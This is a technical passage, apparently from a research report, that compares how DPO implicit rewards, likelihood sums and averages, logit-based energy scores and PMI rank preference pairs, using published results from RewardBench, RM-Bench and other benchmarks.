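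The general theory assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to its starting point so that a linear approximation holds. The example doesn't need this assumption because its reward margins are exactly proportional to $\theta$. It does need the imbalance, because the reversal occurs only if comparisons of responses 1 and 3 outnumber each of the other two kinds by more than about 3.6 to 1. We get this threshold by setting the derivative of the loss at $\theta = 0$ to zero.

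The single parameter matters even more, because no value of $\theta$ produces the true order of 2, then 1, then 3. Response 1 comes last if $\theta$ is negative, and response 2 comes last if it is positive. Gopalan and colleagues say their method, AuxDPO, keeps the correct ordering here, but its probabilities of 0.19, 0.51 and 0.30 for responses 1, 2 and 3 put the worst response ahead of the middle one. AuxDPO does rank the best response first, which is the most this policy can do.

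It is less clear whether large language models are constrained in a comparable way. They can't represent every possible reward function, but they may have enough capacity to fit the pairs that people actually label. Gopalan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. When they train only a model's last layer or a small set of added weights, AuxDPO outperforms DPO by a significant margin. However, they measure this by comparing the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, while their theory is about implicit rewards. In the three-response example, the two scores give the same ranking because the reference model is uniform. A pretrained reference model is far from uniform, so a gain in log-probability ranking accuracy doesn't directly show that the implicit reward has moved closer to the true one.

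## Energy scores

In work on language models, "energy" can mean two kinds of number. One is the negative log-likelihood of a response, and using it in place of the likelihood cannot change a preference accuracy. The other is a score computed without a normalized probability, such as a sum of a model's raw outputs or the output of a separately trained network, and it can order a pair of responses differently from the likelihood. In statistics, "energy score" has a third meaning, a rule for grading probabilistic forecasts.

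### Negative log-likelihood under another name

The energy Li uses, in total or per token, is the corresponding log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so accuracy stays the same when the lower-energy response counts as preferred. Li finds that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives the chosen response the higher average log-likelihood, and therefore the lower per-token energy, in 77.05% of 5,120 RewardBench pairs. Counting the higher-energy response as preferred by mistake would give an accuracy of 22.95%. Total and per-token energy can still rank a pair differently, for the same reason that total and average log-likelihood can.

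### Scores from raw logits

Before it outputs probabilities, a language model computes an unrestricted number for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Write $f_t$ for the logit of the token that actually stands at position $t$, and $V_t$ for the logarithm of the total at that position:

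$$V_t = \log \sum_{v} e^{f_t(v)}, \qquad \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = f_t - V_t$$

Skipping the softmax and adding up the logits gives an unnormalized score for the response, and its negative is an energy. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, write out how this score relates to the likelihood:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t = \log \pi(y \mid x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t$$

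The last sum depends on the response, because each $V_t$ depends on the text before position $t$. Unlike the $\log Z(x)$ in DPO's derivation, it therefore doesn't cancel within a pair, so the two scores can rank the pair differently.

A more basic problem is that a model's probabilities do not determine its summed logits. Adding the same constant to every logit at a position leaves the softmax unchanged, as *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2022) points out. In the previous section's example, the chosen response has 120 tokens and a log-likelihood of −108, and the rejected one has 80 tokens and a log-likelihood of −88. If every $V_t$ is zero, the summed logits are also −108 and −88, so the rejected response scores higher. Adding 1 to every logit changes the sums to 12 and −8, so the chosen response scores higher, even though the model generates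 text with the same probabilities as before.

If the constant may vary with the preceding text, it can put two responses that differ before their last token in either order. Two models that behave identically could then have raw-logit accuracies of 0% and 100%. Ordinary next-token training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not constrain the overall level of the logits. Wang and colleagues use this freedom by defining a token's energy as its negative logit and adding a training objective that gives the level a meaning.

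The normalizer is sometimes called "energy" too. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) defines the energy of a position as $-V_t$ and interprets it as the model's uncertainty about the next token. In a test with a 3B model on the puzzle game Sokoban, this energy, averaged over the tokens that encode moves, had a rank correlation of 0.54 with how much rewards varied among attempts. The average over whole responses had no relation to that variation distinguishable from noise. This energy doesn't depend on which token comes next, so it is not a score for the response in the sense used here. It also changes when a constant is added to the logits.

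### How logit rewards add up to the likelihood

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, get from logits back to likelihood by way of reinforcement learning. In the maximum-entropy version of that theory, the value of choosing a token is its immediate reward plus a soft maximum over the values of the tokens that could follow. Gu and colleagues assume that a model's logits are these values and solve for the immediate reward $u_t$:

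$$u_t = f_t - V_{t+1}$$

Each logit is now paired with the normalizer of the next position. Adding up the rewards and regrouping pairs it with its own:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (f_t - V_t) + V_1 - V_{T+1} = \log \pi(y \mid x) + V_1$$

The last term, $V_{T+1}$, is zero by definition because nothing follows the end of the response. The first, $V_1$, depends only on the prompt and cancels within a pair. Here is the three-token response from the first section, with invented normalizers and with the third token taken as the one that ends the response:

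| Position | $V_t$ | Logit $f_t$ | Log-probability $f_t - V_t$ | Reward $f_t - V_{t+1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.31 | −0.69 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.08 | −0.92 | −4.92 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.61 | −1.39 | 5.61 |
| Sum | 15 | 12.00 | −3.00 | 2.00 |

The rewards sum to 2, which is the log-likelihood of −3 plus $V_1 = 5$. The rewards for individual tokens differ greatly from the log-probabilities, so the two would rate tokens very differently, but their sums rank whole responses to the same prompt in the same order.

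Subtracting the next position's normalizer therefore removes the difference between logits and likelihood. Without this subtraction, the summed normalizers remain, which total 15 in this example. A difference also remains if one cuts responses off before they end, because $V_{T+1}$ is then not zero and depends on the text so far. It remains, too, if one runs the model for another step after the end token and subtracts the normalizer computed there.

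When scores are divided by length, the ranking can also depend on whether $V_1$ is dropped first. Gu and colleagues drop it and then divide by the number of tokens, which gives the average log-likelihood. If they divided first, each response would keep a term $V_1 / T$, which is larger for the shorter one. In the worked pair, a $V_1$ above 48 would be enough to reverse the ranking of the averages. The derivation ends with the sum and doesn't include the division. Gu and colleagues say dividing avoids a bias towards longer responses, although a summed log-likelihood favours shorter ones.

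### A reward model inside every language model?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, derive the same identity and conclude from it that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a powerful reward model. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the argument and concludes that pretraining builds a reward function for the logical consistency of the data. But the reward in this identity is only the log-likelihood plus a constant for each prompt. Its preference accuracy on complete responses therefore has to equal that of the summed log-likelihood, and the identity doesn't determine how high that accuracy is.

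Li and colleagues do offer a reason to expect it to be high. They prove that the preferences predicted by the reward are close to the true ones if the model closely matches an expert whose writing is optimal for the true reward, apart from some deliberate randomness. The result depends mostly on that assumption, but people also write some things often because they are common or easy to say. Gu and colleagues note that "pros and cons" may get a higher probability than "cons and pros", which means the same, and they correct their likelihood scores with the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about which response is best.

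The bound in the proof is also loose. It limits the error in a predicted preference to $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$, where $H$ is the response length in tokens, $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest error in any token's log-probability, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. The error in a predicted preference can never exceed 1, so with $\alpha = 1$ and $H = 500$, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.004.

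Li and colleagues also count as a special case the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is correct. This is the likelihood of a verdict, given a prompt that contains the response, and it may not agree with the likelihood of the response itself. A good result with this score therefore would not show that the response's own likelihood tracks quality.

Blondel and colleagues use the identity to prove a one-to-one correspondence between autoregressive models, which normalize at each token, and energy-based models, which normalize once over all possible responses. Converting logits to an energy is easy: one subtracts the next normalizer at every position except the last. The reverse conversion requires working backwards from the ends of all possible responses, which is infeasible for real vocabularies. So every energy function corresponds to some language model,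 but having the energy doesn't provide a practical way to compute that model's next-token probabilities.

The correspondence also shows why the word "energy" alone doesn't identify a score, even for an ideally trained policy. The policy that solves the penalized reward problem has energy

$$-\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta} + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

up to a constant for each prompt. Ranking by this whole expression gives the policy's ranking accuracy. Someone who trains a network on $r$ alone and calls $-r$ the energy gets the order of the implicit reward instead.

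### Energies with their own training

A separately trained energy can reflect information that the language model's likelihood never used, so it is hard to tell whether a gain comes from that information or from the form of the score. One early experiment separates the two fairly well. In *Energy-Based Reranking*, Bhattacharyya, Rooshenas and colleagues (2020) drew 100 translations of each sentence from a translation model and compared different scores for picking one. They measured quality by BLEU, which counts overlaps with a human translation. Their energy network was a small trainable layer on top of the language model BERT, trained to give lower energy to translations with higher BLEU.

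| Rule for picking one of 100 German-English translations | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Highest log-probability | 33.98 |
| Lowest energy, trained to tell human text from model text | 34.47 |
| Lowest energy, trained on BLEU order, sees only the translation | 35.68 |
| Lowest energy, trained on BLEU order, also sees the source sentence | 37.58 |
| Best possible choice | 67.54 |

For most sentences, log-probability was only weakly correlated with BLEU among the samples. An energy trained to recognise human text did little better. The gain was more than three times as large when a similar network was trained to rank samples by BLEU, so the training target mattered much more than the lack of normalization. Even the best energy closed only about a tenth of the gap to the best possible choice.

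Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, kept the language model's likelihood and added an energy to it:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-E(x, y)}$$

The energy network $E$ was trained to distinguish human text from the language model's output. With enough data and capacity, $-E$ converges to the text's log-probability under human writing minus its log-probability under the language model. This is a reference-ratio score, with human writing as the policy and the language model as the reference.

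Like any reference ratio, an energy score can rank texts wrongly when used on its own. When Bakhtin and colleagues swapped or replaced words in human text, the negative log-likelihood always rose on average, as it should. The energy changed only when the edits were near the beginning or end of a passage, and there it fell, wrongly rating the damaged text as better. The energy network had trained on human and machine text but not on text damaged in this way. The likelihood would be the safer score for comparing clean and damaged passages.

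Combining the base model with the energy network improved the writing. Raters compared continuations of 333 news passages and preferred the combined model's in about 56 to 60% of cases when the energy network could read the text in both directions. When the network read only left to right, raters preferred the combined model to the base model 53% of the time, which is compatible with chance, even though this version also predicted held-out text clearly better than the base model did.

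More recent energies are often explicit reward models with the sign reversed. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought*, trained a small network to give correct solutions to mathematics problems lower energy than incorrect ones. Their loss for a pair is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{E(y_w) - E(y_l)}\right) = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) \quad \text{with } r = -E$$

which is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model. Choosing the lowest-energy solution out of 256 from Llama 3 8B gave the right answer on 90.7% of problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on 63.7% in the harder MATH set. The model itself is listed at 76.6% and 28.9%.

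Much of that gain may come from having 256 attempts to choose from. The main comparison is with other trained models, not with picking from the same attempts by likelihood. Jiang and colleagues' "ranking accuracy" is the share of problems on which the selected solution is correct, which can differ widely from accuracy on pairs. Suppose 128 of the 256 solutions are correct and one wrong solution has the lowest energy. If every other wrong solution has higher energy than all the correct ones, the energy ranks 99.2% of the pairs correctly, but the selected solution is still wrong.

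*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) assigns an energy to each possible reward value, given an existing reward model's internal representation of the prompt and response. The method starts from that model's reward and adjusts it in up to 50 steps towards the value with the lowest energy. The final score is the adjusted reward, not the energy. Applying the same increasing function to every response's reward couldn't change accuracy, so any change comes from treating responses differently.

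With a 44-million-parameter reward model, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 55.1% to 56.2%. Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 78.2% on chat, but rose from 31.0% to 35.5% on hard chat, from 40.9% to 42.4% on safety and from 67.5% to 68.5% on reasoning. Some of these changes could come from noise in the scores, because the method starts from a random value whenever the original reward is outside the range from −2 to 2, and reordering pairs at random moves accuracy towards 50%. But noise can't explain the gain on reasoning, or the rise from 52.1% to 58.1% on harmlessness pairs in a second benchmark, RMB, because both moved accuracy further from 50%.

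### DPO without the log-softmax

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, brings raw logits into preference training itself. It argues that DPO learns inefficiently because it works on token probabilities over a large vocabulary full of rare tokens, and it proposes removing the log-softmax from the implicit reward. Taken literally, this replaces each log-probability with a logit:

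$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(f_t - f_t^{\text{ref}}\right) = \text{implicit reward} + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(V_t - V_t^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

This score does not subtract the next position's normalizer, so the extra sum remains and can reverse the order of a pair. The paper's abstract reports that the change makes the implicit reward model more effective, but gives no figure.

An improvement is plausible because a raw logit is simpler to raise than a log-probability. To raise a token's log-probability, training pushes its logit up and all the other logits at that position down, in proportion to their probabilities. To raise a raw logit, training only has to push up that logit. But the model can also reduce its loss by raising all the logits along the chosen response by the same amount, which increases the modified reward and leaves every probability unchanged. Higher accuracy under this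 reward would make the model a better grader of responses, but wouldn't imply that it had become more likely to write the chosen ones.

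## Released models scored with and without a reference model

Algebra shows that two scores can rank models differently. The most direct evidence on whether this happens with real models is in an appendix to the RewardBench paper, where Lambert and colleagues score 14 released DPO models twice, once by implicit reward and once by the policy's likelihood alone. Every model does worse without the reference model, by 11.6 points on average, and a different model ranks first.

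### How the ranking changes

| Model | Accuracy with reference (%) | Rank | Accuracy without reference (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 1 | 64.2 | 5 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 78.8 | 2 | 62.9 | 7 |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 78.6 | 3 | 65.6 | 2 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | 78.0 | 4 | 62.5 | 8 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 76.1 | 5 | 61.3 | 11 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 75.4 | 6 | 64.5 | 4 |
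| StableLM-Zephyr-3B | 74.9 | 7 | 61.4 | 10 |
| Matter-0.1-7B-DPO | 72.7 | 8 | 59.6 | 14 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 72.2 | 9 | 64.1 | 6 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 72.0 | 10 | 65.3 | 3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 11 | 66.8 | 1 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 70.4 | 12 | 62.4 | 9 |
| StableLM-2-Zephyr-1.6B | 70.2 | 13 | 60.2 | 12 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 69.7 | 14 | 60.0 | 13 |

Without the reference model, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat rises from 11th to first and Mixtral falls from first to fifth. Of the 91 pairs of models, 35 change order. The rank correlation between the two columns, calculated here from the published scores, is 0.31, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The scores span 7.2 points without the reference and 12.5 with it, so some of the new order may be sampling noise.

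The effect of model size also depends on the score. As the three Qwen models get larger, their accuracy rises slightly with the reference model, from 71.3% to 72.2%, but falls without it, from 66.8% to 64.1%.

Lambert and colleagues mention that the developers of Mixtral and the three Qwen models do not document which reference model they used. Without these four models the correlation, again calculated here, rises to 0.73. The rise comes from leaving out the Qwen models, since leaving out only those three gives 0.74, while leaving out only Mixtral gives 0.29. Mixtral's reference model is also undocumented, so missing documentation alone does not explain the rise.

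The Qwen models differ from the rest mainly on one of the benchmark's four sections. These are the average changes, in points, when the reference model is dropped:

| Section | All 14 models | Three Qwen models | Other 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −0.3 | +30.5 | −8.8 |
| Chat Hard | −20.8 | −29.9 | −18.3 |
| Safety | −28.3 | −28.4 | −28.3 |
| Reasoning | +3.2 | +2.1 | +3.6 |

Qwen1.5-7B-Chat ranks first without the reference only because it gains 35.8 points on Chat. If it had lost 8.8 points there like the others, its average would be 55.7%, the lowest of all. Chat is meant to be an easy section, since many of its pairs compare a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's. Yet in RewardBench's main results, which differ somewhat from those in the appendix, the Qwen models score only 54 to 62% on Chat with the reference, while most other DPO models score above 90%.

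An unsuitable reference model could explain this. A later version of the Allen Institute for AI's instructions for its *RewardBench* code scores a small Qwen chat model against the pretrained model of the same size. If Lambert and colleagues did the same with the larger Qwen chat models, and if Qwen's developers fine-tuned on example conversations before starting DPO, the ratio would combine the effects of fine-tuning and DPO. But the examples in the earlier instructions also score the two StableLM models against pretrained models, and both models rank Chat pairs well.

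The Qwen models also do unusually well on Chat Hard when scored with the reference, at 66 to 70%. In many of those pairs, the rejected response looks polished but answers a slightly different prompt. A score that tended to be lower for polished text would do badly on Chat and well on Chat Hard, as happens here. I suspect the ratio has this tendency for these models, whether because of the reference or the training data.

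The 0.31 is partly due to something odd in the Qwen models' scores with the reference. The 0.73 is probably a better guide to models with a known reference, although it is based on only ten models, several from the same developers. Among those ten, 10 of the 45 pairs of models change order.

### Why Safety falls and Reasoning does not

Most Safety pairs compare a refusal with a harmful answer. A pretrained model has seen far more text that answers questions than text that declines to, so it may well give the harmful answer a higher likelihood. Preference training can narrow that gap without closing it, in which case only the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. On Chat Hard, subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood removes some of the score that any language model would give an off-topic response for being fluent.

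Reasoning consists largely of code pairs in which the correct and buggy versions differ by a token or two. A reference model that is competent at code tends to assign the correct version a higher probability before any preference training, which helps tell the two apart. The ratio subtracts this information and keeps only what training changed. Eleven of the 14 models score higher on Reasoning without the reference model, and Nous-Hermes gains 13.7 points.

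The 11.6-point average loss therefore depends on what the benchmark contains. RewardBench gives each section equal weight in this comparison. On a code-only benchmark, most of these models would score higher by likelihood.

### Sums or averages?

Lambert and colleagues define the reference-free score by comparing $\pi(y_1 \mid x)$ with $\pi(y_2 \mid x)$, which amounts to comparing summed log-likelihoods. They add that one could normalize these in different ways. Neither this discussion nor AI2's instructions for running the benchmark say whether the published column uses sums or averages.

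The Safety results suggest that the scores without a reference model are per-token averages rather than sums. The chosen response is a refusal in 490 of the 740 Safety pairs, so a score that always picked the refusal would get 66%, and one that always picked the compliant answer would get 34%. Refusals tend to be short, which should help them under a sum. But Nous-Hermes loses 48.7 points on Safety when the reference model is removed, so its accuracy without one is at most 51.3%. This isn't conclusive, because a model could assign refusals such low probability that they lose even under a sum.

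If the column does use averages, the comparison both removes the reference model and divides by length, and the published figures can't separate the two effects.

### Using the wrong reference model

Lambert and colleagues also tried a "wrong" reference, meaning a similar but different base model. They report, without giving figures, that accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. This is worse than using no reference, which gave these models accuracies of 60 to 67%.

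Write $\pi_{\text{other}}$ for the wrong reference. The new score splits into two parts:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{other}}(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{other}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first part is the intended reference-ratio score. The second compares two base models that differ in training data, formatting and perhaps tokenization, and there is no particular reason to expect it to correlate with human preferences.

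The second part can easily be larger than the first. Suppose the two base models' log-likelihood margins each have a standard deviation of 47, as in Yang and colleagues' data, and a correlation of 0.95. The difference between the two margins still has a standard deviation of about 15, which is more than the shift of 11 that ideal DPO training produced in the earlier example pair.

The subtraction also explains why a wrong reference model can be worse than none. Both base models assign higher likelihood to working code and relevant answers than to broken code and irrelevant ones. Subtracting one log-likelihood from the other cancels much of this shared tendency, and the remaining score mostly reflects which of the two models is more likely to have written the text.

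### A comparison with a documented reference

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner test because the model that DPO training started from is known. It scores four 13B models, trained with DPO on different datasets, with and without the reference model, Tulu-2-13B. It also scores four explicit reward models trained on the same datasets.

| Accuracy on RM-Bench (%) | HH-RLHF | StackExchange | Nectar | Chatbot Arena |
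|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO model, with reference | 62.1 | 59.9 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Explicit reward model | 60.1 | 56.9 | 54.1 | 52.2 |
| DPO model, without reference | 54.4 | 53.6 | 44.6 | 47.8 |

Dropping the reference lowers accuracy by 6 to 14 points, so undocumented references can't be the only reason for the loss on RewardBench. Only Nectar and Chatbot Arena trade places in the ranking of the four DPO models. The DPO models beat the explicit reward models on all four datasets with the reference but lose to them on all four without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO models show promise as reward models, and this holds only for the implicit reward.

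Some of the drop comes from how the benchmark handles length. For each prompt, RM-Bench has a correct and an incorrect response, both written by GPT-4o, in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. It compares every correct version with every incorrect version, giving nine pairs per prompt. In a third of these pairs the correct response has the more elaborate style, in a third the incorrect one does, and in the rest the styles match.

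Liu and colleagues' score without a reference is the summed log-likelihood. In the chat domain the short responses average 40 tokens and the detailed ones at least 350, so the sum will nearly always pick the short one. It then gets the first third of the pairs wrong and the second third right, whatever the model knows about the facts. If length decided every pair of unequal style in this way, overall accuracy would be

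$$\frac{0 + 100 + A_{\text{same}}}{3}$$

where $A_{\text{same}}$ is the percentage correct among pairs of the same style. The benchmark's lowest score without a reference, 44.6%, would then correspond to 34% on such pairs, and its highest, 54.4%, to 63%. Lengths are closer in mathematics and code, so the real effect is weaker. Still, an overall figure near 50% may hide much larger differences in how well models tell right answers from wrong ones.

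Implicit rewards have style biases of their own, and these can point in opposite directions. Two DPO models on RM-Bench's main leaderboard have almost the same overall accuracy:

| Accuracy (%) | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | Tulu-2-DPO-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response more elaborate | 57.5 | 86.9 |
| Same style | 67.6 | 66.7 |
| Incorrect response more elaborate | 69.4 | 37.7 |
| Overall | 64.8 | 63.8 |

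Tulu's implicit reward strongly favours elaborate responses, as do most of the explicit reward models on the leaderboard. SOLAR's slightly favours plain ones. On RewardBench SOLAR also resembles the Qwen models, with a relatively low score on Chat and a high one on Chat Hard. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the policy or the reference model is responsible for these patterns.

### Implicit rewards on other benchmarks

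The comparison of the 14 models leaves out RewardBench's section of older preference test sets. DPO models do poorly on that section even when scored with their reference models. Tulu-2-DPO-70B averages 52.8% and the three Qwen models average 41 to 43%, while the best explicit reward models reach about 75%. Some of these reward models had trained on data from the same collections, but Lambert and colleagues point out that others, such as the Starling models, had not.

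*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces pairs with sets of four responses, only one of which is correct, so random guessing scores 25%. The highest-scoring models it lists are explicit reward models and language models prompted to act as judges. One section, Ties, instead has questions with several correct answers. Part of the section's score depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

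This makes the size of the margins matter, so two scores that always agree on accuracy can disagree on Ties. Suppose two correct answers have log-likelihoods of −2 and −5 and a wrong one has −9. The model passes on log-likelihood because the gap between the lower correct answer and the wrong one is 4, which exceeds the spread of 3 between the correct answers. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.135, 0.0067 and 0.0001, so the model fails if probability is the score, with a gap of 0.0066 and a spread of 0.13.

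*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model adapts to what the user asks for. Each of its 1,097 tasks has four responses in different styles and a prompt written to suit each one, such as a request for a precise legal definition or for an explanation aimed at teenagers. Each response is therefore the right choice for only one of the four prompts.

With this design, a score that ignores the prompt gets exactly 50% accuracy, apart from ties. If it ranks response A above response B, it is right for the prompt written for A and wrong for the one written for B. A general bias toward long, fluent or formal text therefore can't raise accuracy above chance.

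Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO gets 55.4% by this measure, a second DPO model gets 54.5%, and the explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family gets 62.7%. In picking the best of all four responses, where chance is 25%, the Tulu DPO model gets 31.1% and the explicit reward model gets 39.3%.

A policy can have low implicit-reward accuracy here and still follow instructions well. The implicit reward measures only how the policy's probabilities differ from those of the reference model, which has usually already learned to follow instructions.

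Zhou and Li also test EndoRM, which gets 61.3% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Judging by its name, EndoRM is probably the reward proposed in *Generalist Reward Models*, which ranks complete responses in the same order as their summed log-likelihood. If they applied it in that form, a likelihood score beat both implicit rewards, but the models compared also differ in ways other than the score.

### Comparing likelihood with and without the prompt

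Another way to remove a general liking for certain text is to keep the same model and take away the prompt. The resulting score is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between prompt and response:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y)$$

PMI measures how much the prompt raises the probability of the response. It compares one model with and without the prompt, whereas the reference-ratio score compares two models given the same prompt. Because $\log \pi(y)$ differs between the two responses in a pair, PMI can rank them in the opposite order from the likelihood.

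Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia. It gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 and "Canberra" 0.2, partly because people write about Sydney more often. Without the question, the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.0001. The question makes "Sydney" 300 times as likely and "Canberra" 2,000 times as likely, so PMI ranks the correct answer first even though "Sydney" has the higher likelihood.

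Researchers have used PMI mainly on multiple-choice questions, where the options are short and differ in how common their words are. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), compared options by average log-likelihood per token on most multiple-choice tests. On ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, it instead divided each option's probability by its probability after a bare cue such as "Answer:". It used this score because it did better on their development data, so even then the best score depended on the dataset.

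*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) explained why the raw probability can mislead. A model spreads its probability over every way of expressing an answer, including wordings that are not among the options, so a correct option can score low because a more common synonym gets most of the probability. The paper's version of PMI divides the raw probability by the option's probability after a short phrase typical of the task. It uses a phrase because a model may behave oddly with no context. This score improved accuracy over the raw probability for GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of various sizes on a range of multiple-choice datasets.

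It is less clear that PMI suits preference pairs. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y)} = \frac{\pi(x \mid y)}{\pi(x)}$$

and $\pi(x)$ is the same for both responses. For a model with consistent probabilities, ranking by PMI therefore means asking which response makes the prompt easier to guess. This fits RMGAP, where the right response is the one written in the style that the prompt requests. It fits RewardBench's code pairs much less well, because a program with one wrong character reveals the task about as clearly as the correct program does.

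## Total against per-token likelihood in existing models

Without a reference model, one still has to choose between the sum of a response's token log-likelihoods and their average. That choice decides whether four well-known chat models look slightly better than chance or clearly worse. Chen and colleagues scored all four on AlpacaFarm's validation pairs, which several people had labelled:

| Model | Accuracy by average (%) | Accuracy by sum (%) |
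|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54 | 42 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54 | 40 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53 | 40 |

The sum is informative even at 40% accuracy, because reversing every choice would give 60%, which is higher than any of these models scores using the average. But the information seems to be mostly about length.

The choice of score also changes how far the models fall short of the ideal policy in Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3.1. The shortfall from the median ideal accuracy over several values of $\beta$ is 53 to 59 points by the sum and 19 to 44 points by the average. The gap is large under both scores, but the comparison for the average is rougher because it puts per-token likelihoods into a formula whose preference term applies to whole responses. Dividing the ideal policy's log-likelihoods by two different lengths would also stop $\log Z(x)$ from cancelling.

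### What the sum measures on ordinary preference data

Chen and colleagues' appendix covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to 7B chat models, on samples of 1,000 examples per dataset. The datasets include Synthetic Instruct, which pairs model-written answers to synthetic queries, and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which pairs Reddit comments. SHP counts a comment as preferred if it was posted later than the other and still got more upvotes. The means in this table were calculated for this report from the published scores, with the lowest and highest model scores in brackets.

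| Dataset | Accuracy by average (%) | Accuracy by sum (%) | Gap in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Instruct | 89.6 (56.6–95.1) | 75.5 (65.9–79.6) | 14.1 |
| HH-RLHF, test | 51.5 (49.5–52.9) | 46.3 (45.5–46.7) | 5.2 |
| AlpacaFarm | 53.0 (49.8–55.6) | 41.0 (39.1–42.1) | 12.0 |
| SHP, training | 58.2 (56.3–60.3) | 35.4 (35.1–35.9) | 22.8 |
| SHP, test | 43.6 (40.6–45.3) | 23.7 (23.1–24.8) | 19.9 |

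The accuracies in the sum column fall within narrow ranges. On SHP's training split, GPT-2 gets 35.2% and Llama 2 7B Chat gets 35.4%, although Llama is a far better language model. A score that always picked the shorter response would produce this pattern, because every model's accuracy would equal the share of pairs in which the chosen response is shorter.

The sum probably comes close to this rule on every dataset in the table except Synthetic Instruct. If so, the chosen response is longer in about 54% of the HH-RLHF pairs, 59% of the AlpacaFarm pairs and 65 to 76% of the SHP pairs. Always picking the longer response would then be more accurate on AlpacaFarm than any of the 14 models under either score.

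On UltraFeedback's rankings of four responses, the models' mean accuracy is 1.5% when responses are scored by total log-likelihood and 2.6% when they are scored by average log-likelihood per token. Both are below the 4.2% expected from guessing.

### Do any two models change places?

On AlpacaFarm, Gemma 7B IT ranks first of the 14 models by the average and last by the sum. Of the 91 pairs of models, 32 change order, and 13 of those involve Gemma 7B IT. Most of these reversals are weak evidence, because the models' accuracies by the sum span only three points.

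The reversal is much larger on Synthetic Instruct. GPT-2 beats Gemma 7B IT by 81.5% to 56.6% under the average but loses by 65.9% to 76.5% under the sum. Sampling error can't explain differences of that size. Gemma 7B IT on Synthetic Instruct is also the only case in which a model scores lower under the average than under the sum.

However, Gemma 7B IT may have been scored incorrectly. For AlpacaFarm with tied pairs included, Chen and colleagues list its accuracy under the average as 15.8% in one table and 41% in another. The two tables agree for the other three chat models. The clearest reversal that doesn't involve Gemma 7B IT is also on Synthetic Instruct, where OLMo 7B trails Llama 2 7B Chat by 2.6 points under the average and leads it by 2.8 under the sum.

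The measured effect of instruction tuning can also change direction. On AlpacaFarm, the tuned versions of Gemma and Llama 2 beat their base models by 2.0 and 0.4 points under the average but trail them by 1.3 and 1.9 points under the sum. These gaps are small, but they are a reason not to assume that a comparison of tuned and base models holds under both scores.

### Qwen2.5 on RewardBench

Li reports such a finding, using only the average. These are the accuracies of eight Qwen2.5 models on RewardBench:

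| Model size | Base (%) | Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| 1.5B | 66.5 | 67.2 |
| 3B | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| 7B | 72.6 | 77.1 |

Accuracy rises with size, and the instruction-tuned model is ahead at every size. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 77.1% doesn't show that it agrees with people much more often than the four chat models, which get 53 to 54% on AlpacaFarm by the same score. The two sets of figures have no model in common, and accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are used. Zephyr 7B DPO, for example, gets 95.1% on Synthetic Instruct, 54.3% on AlpacaFarm and 42.5% on SHP's test split, all by the average.

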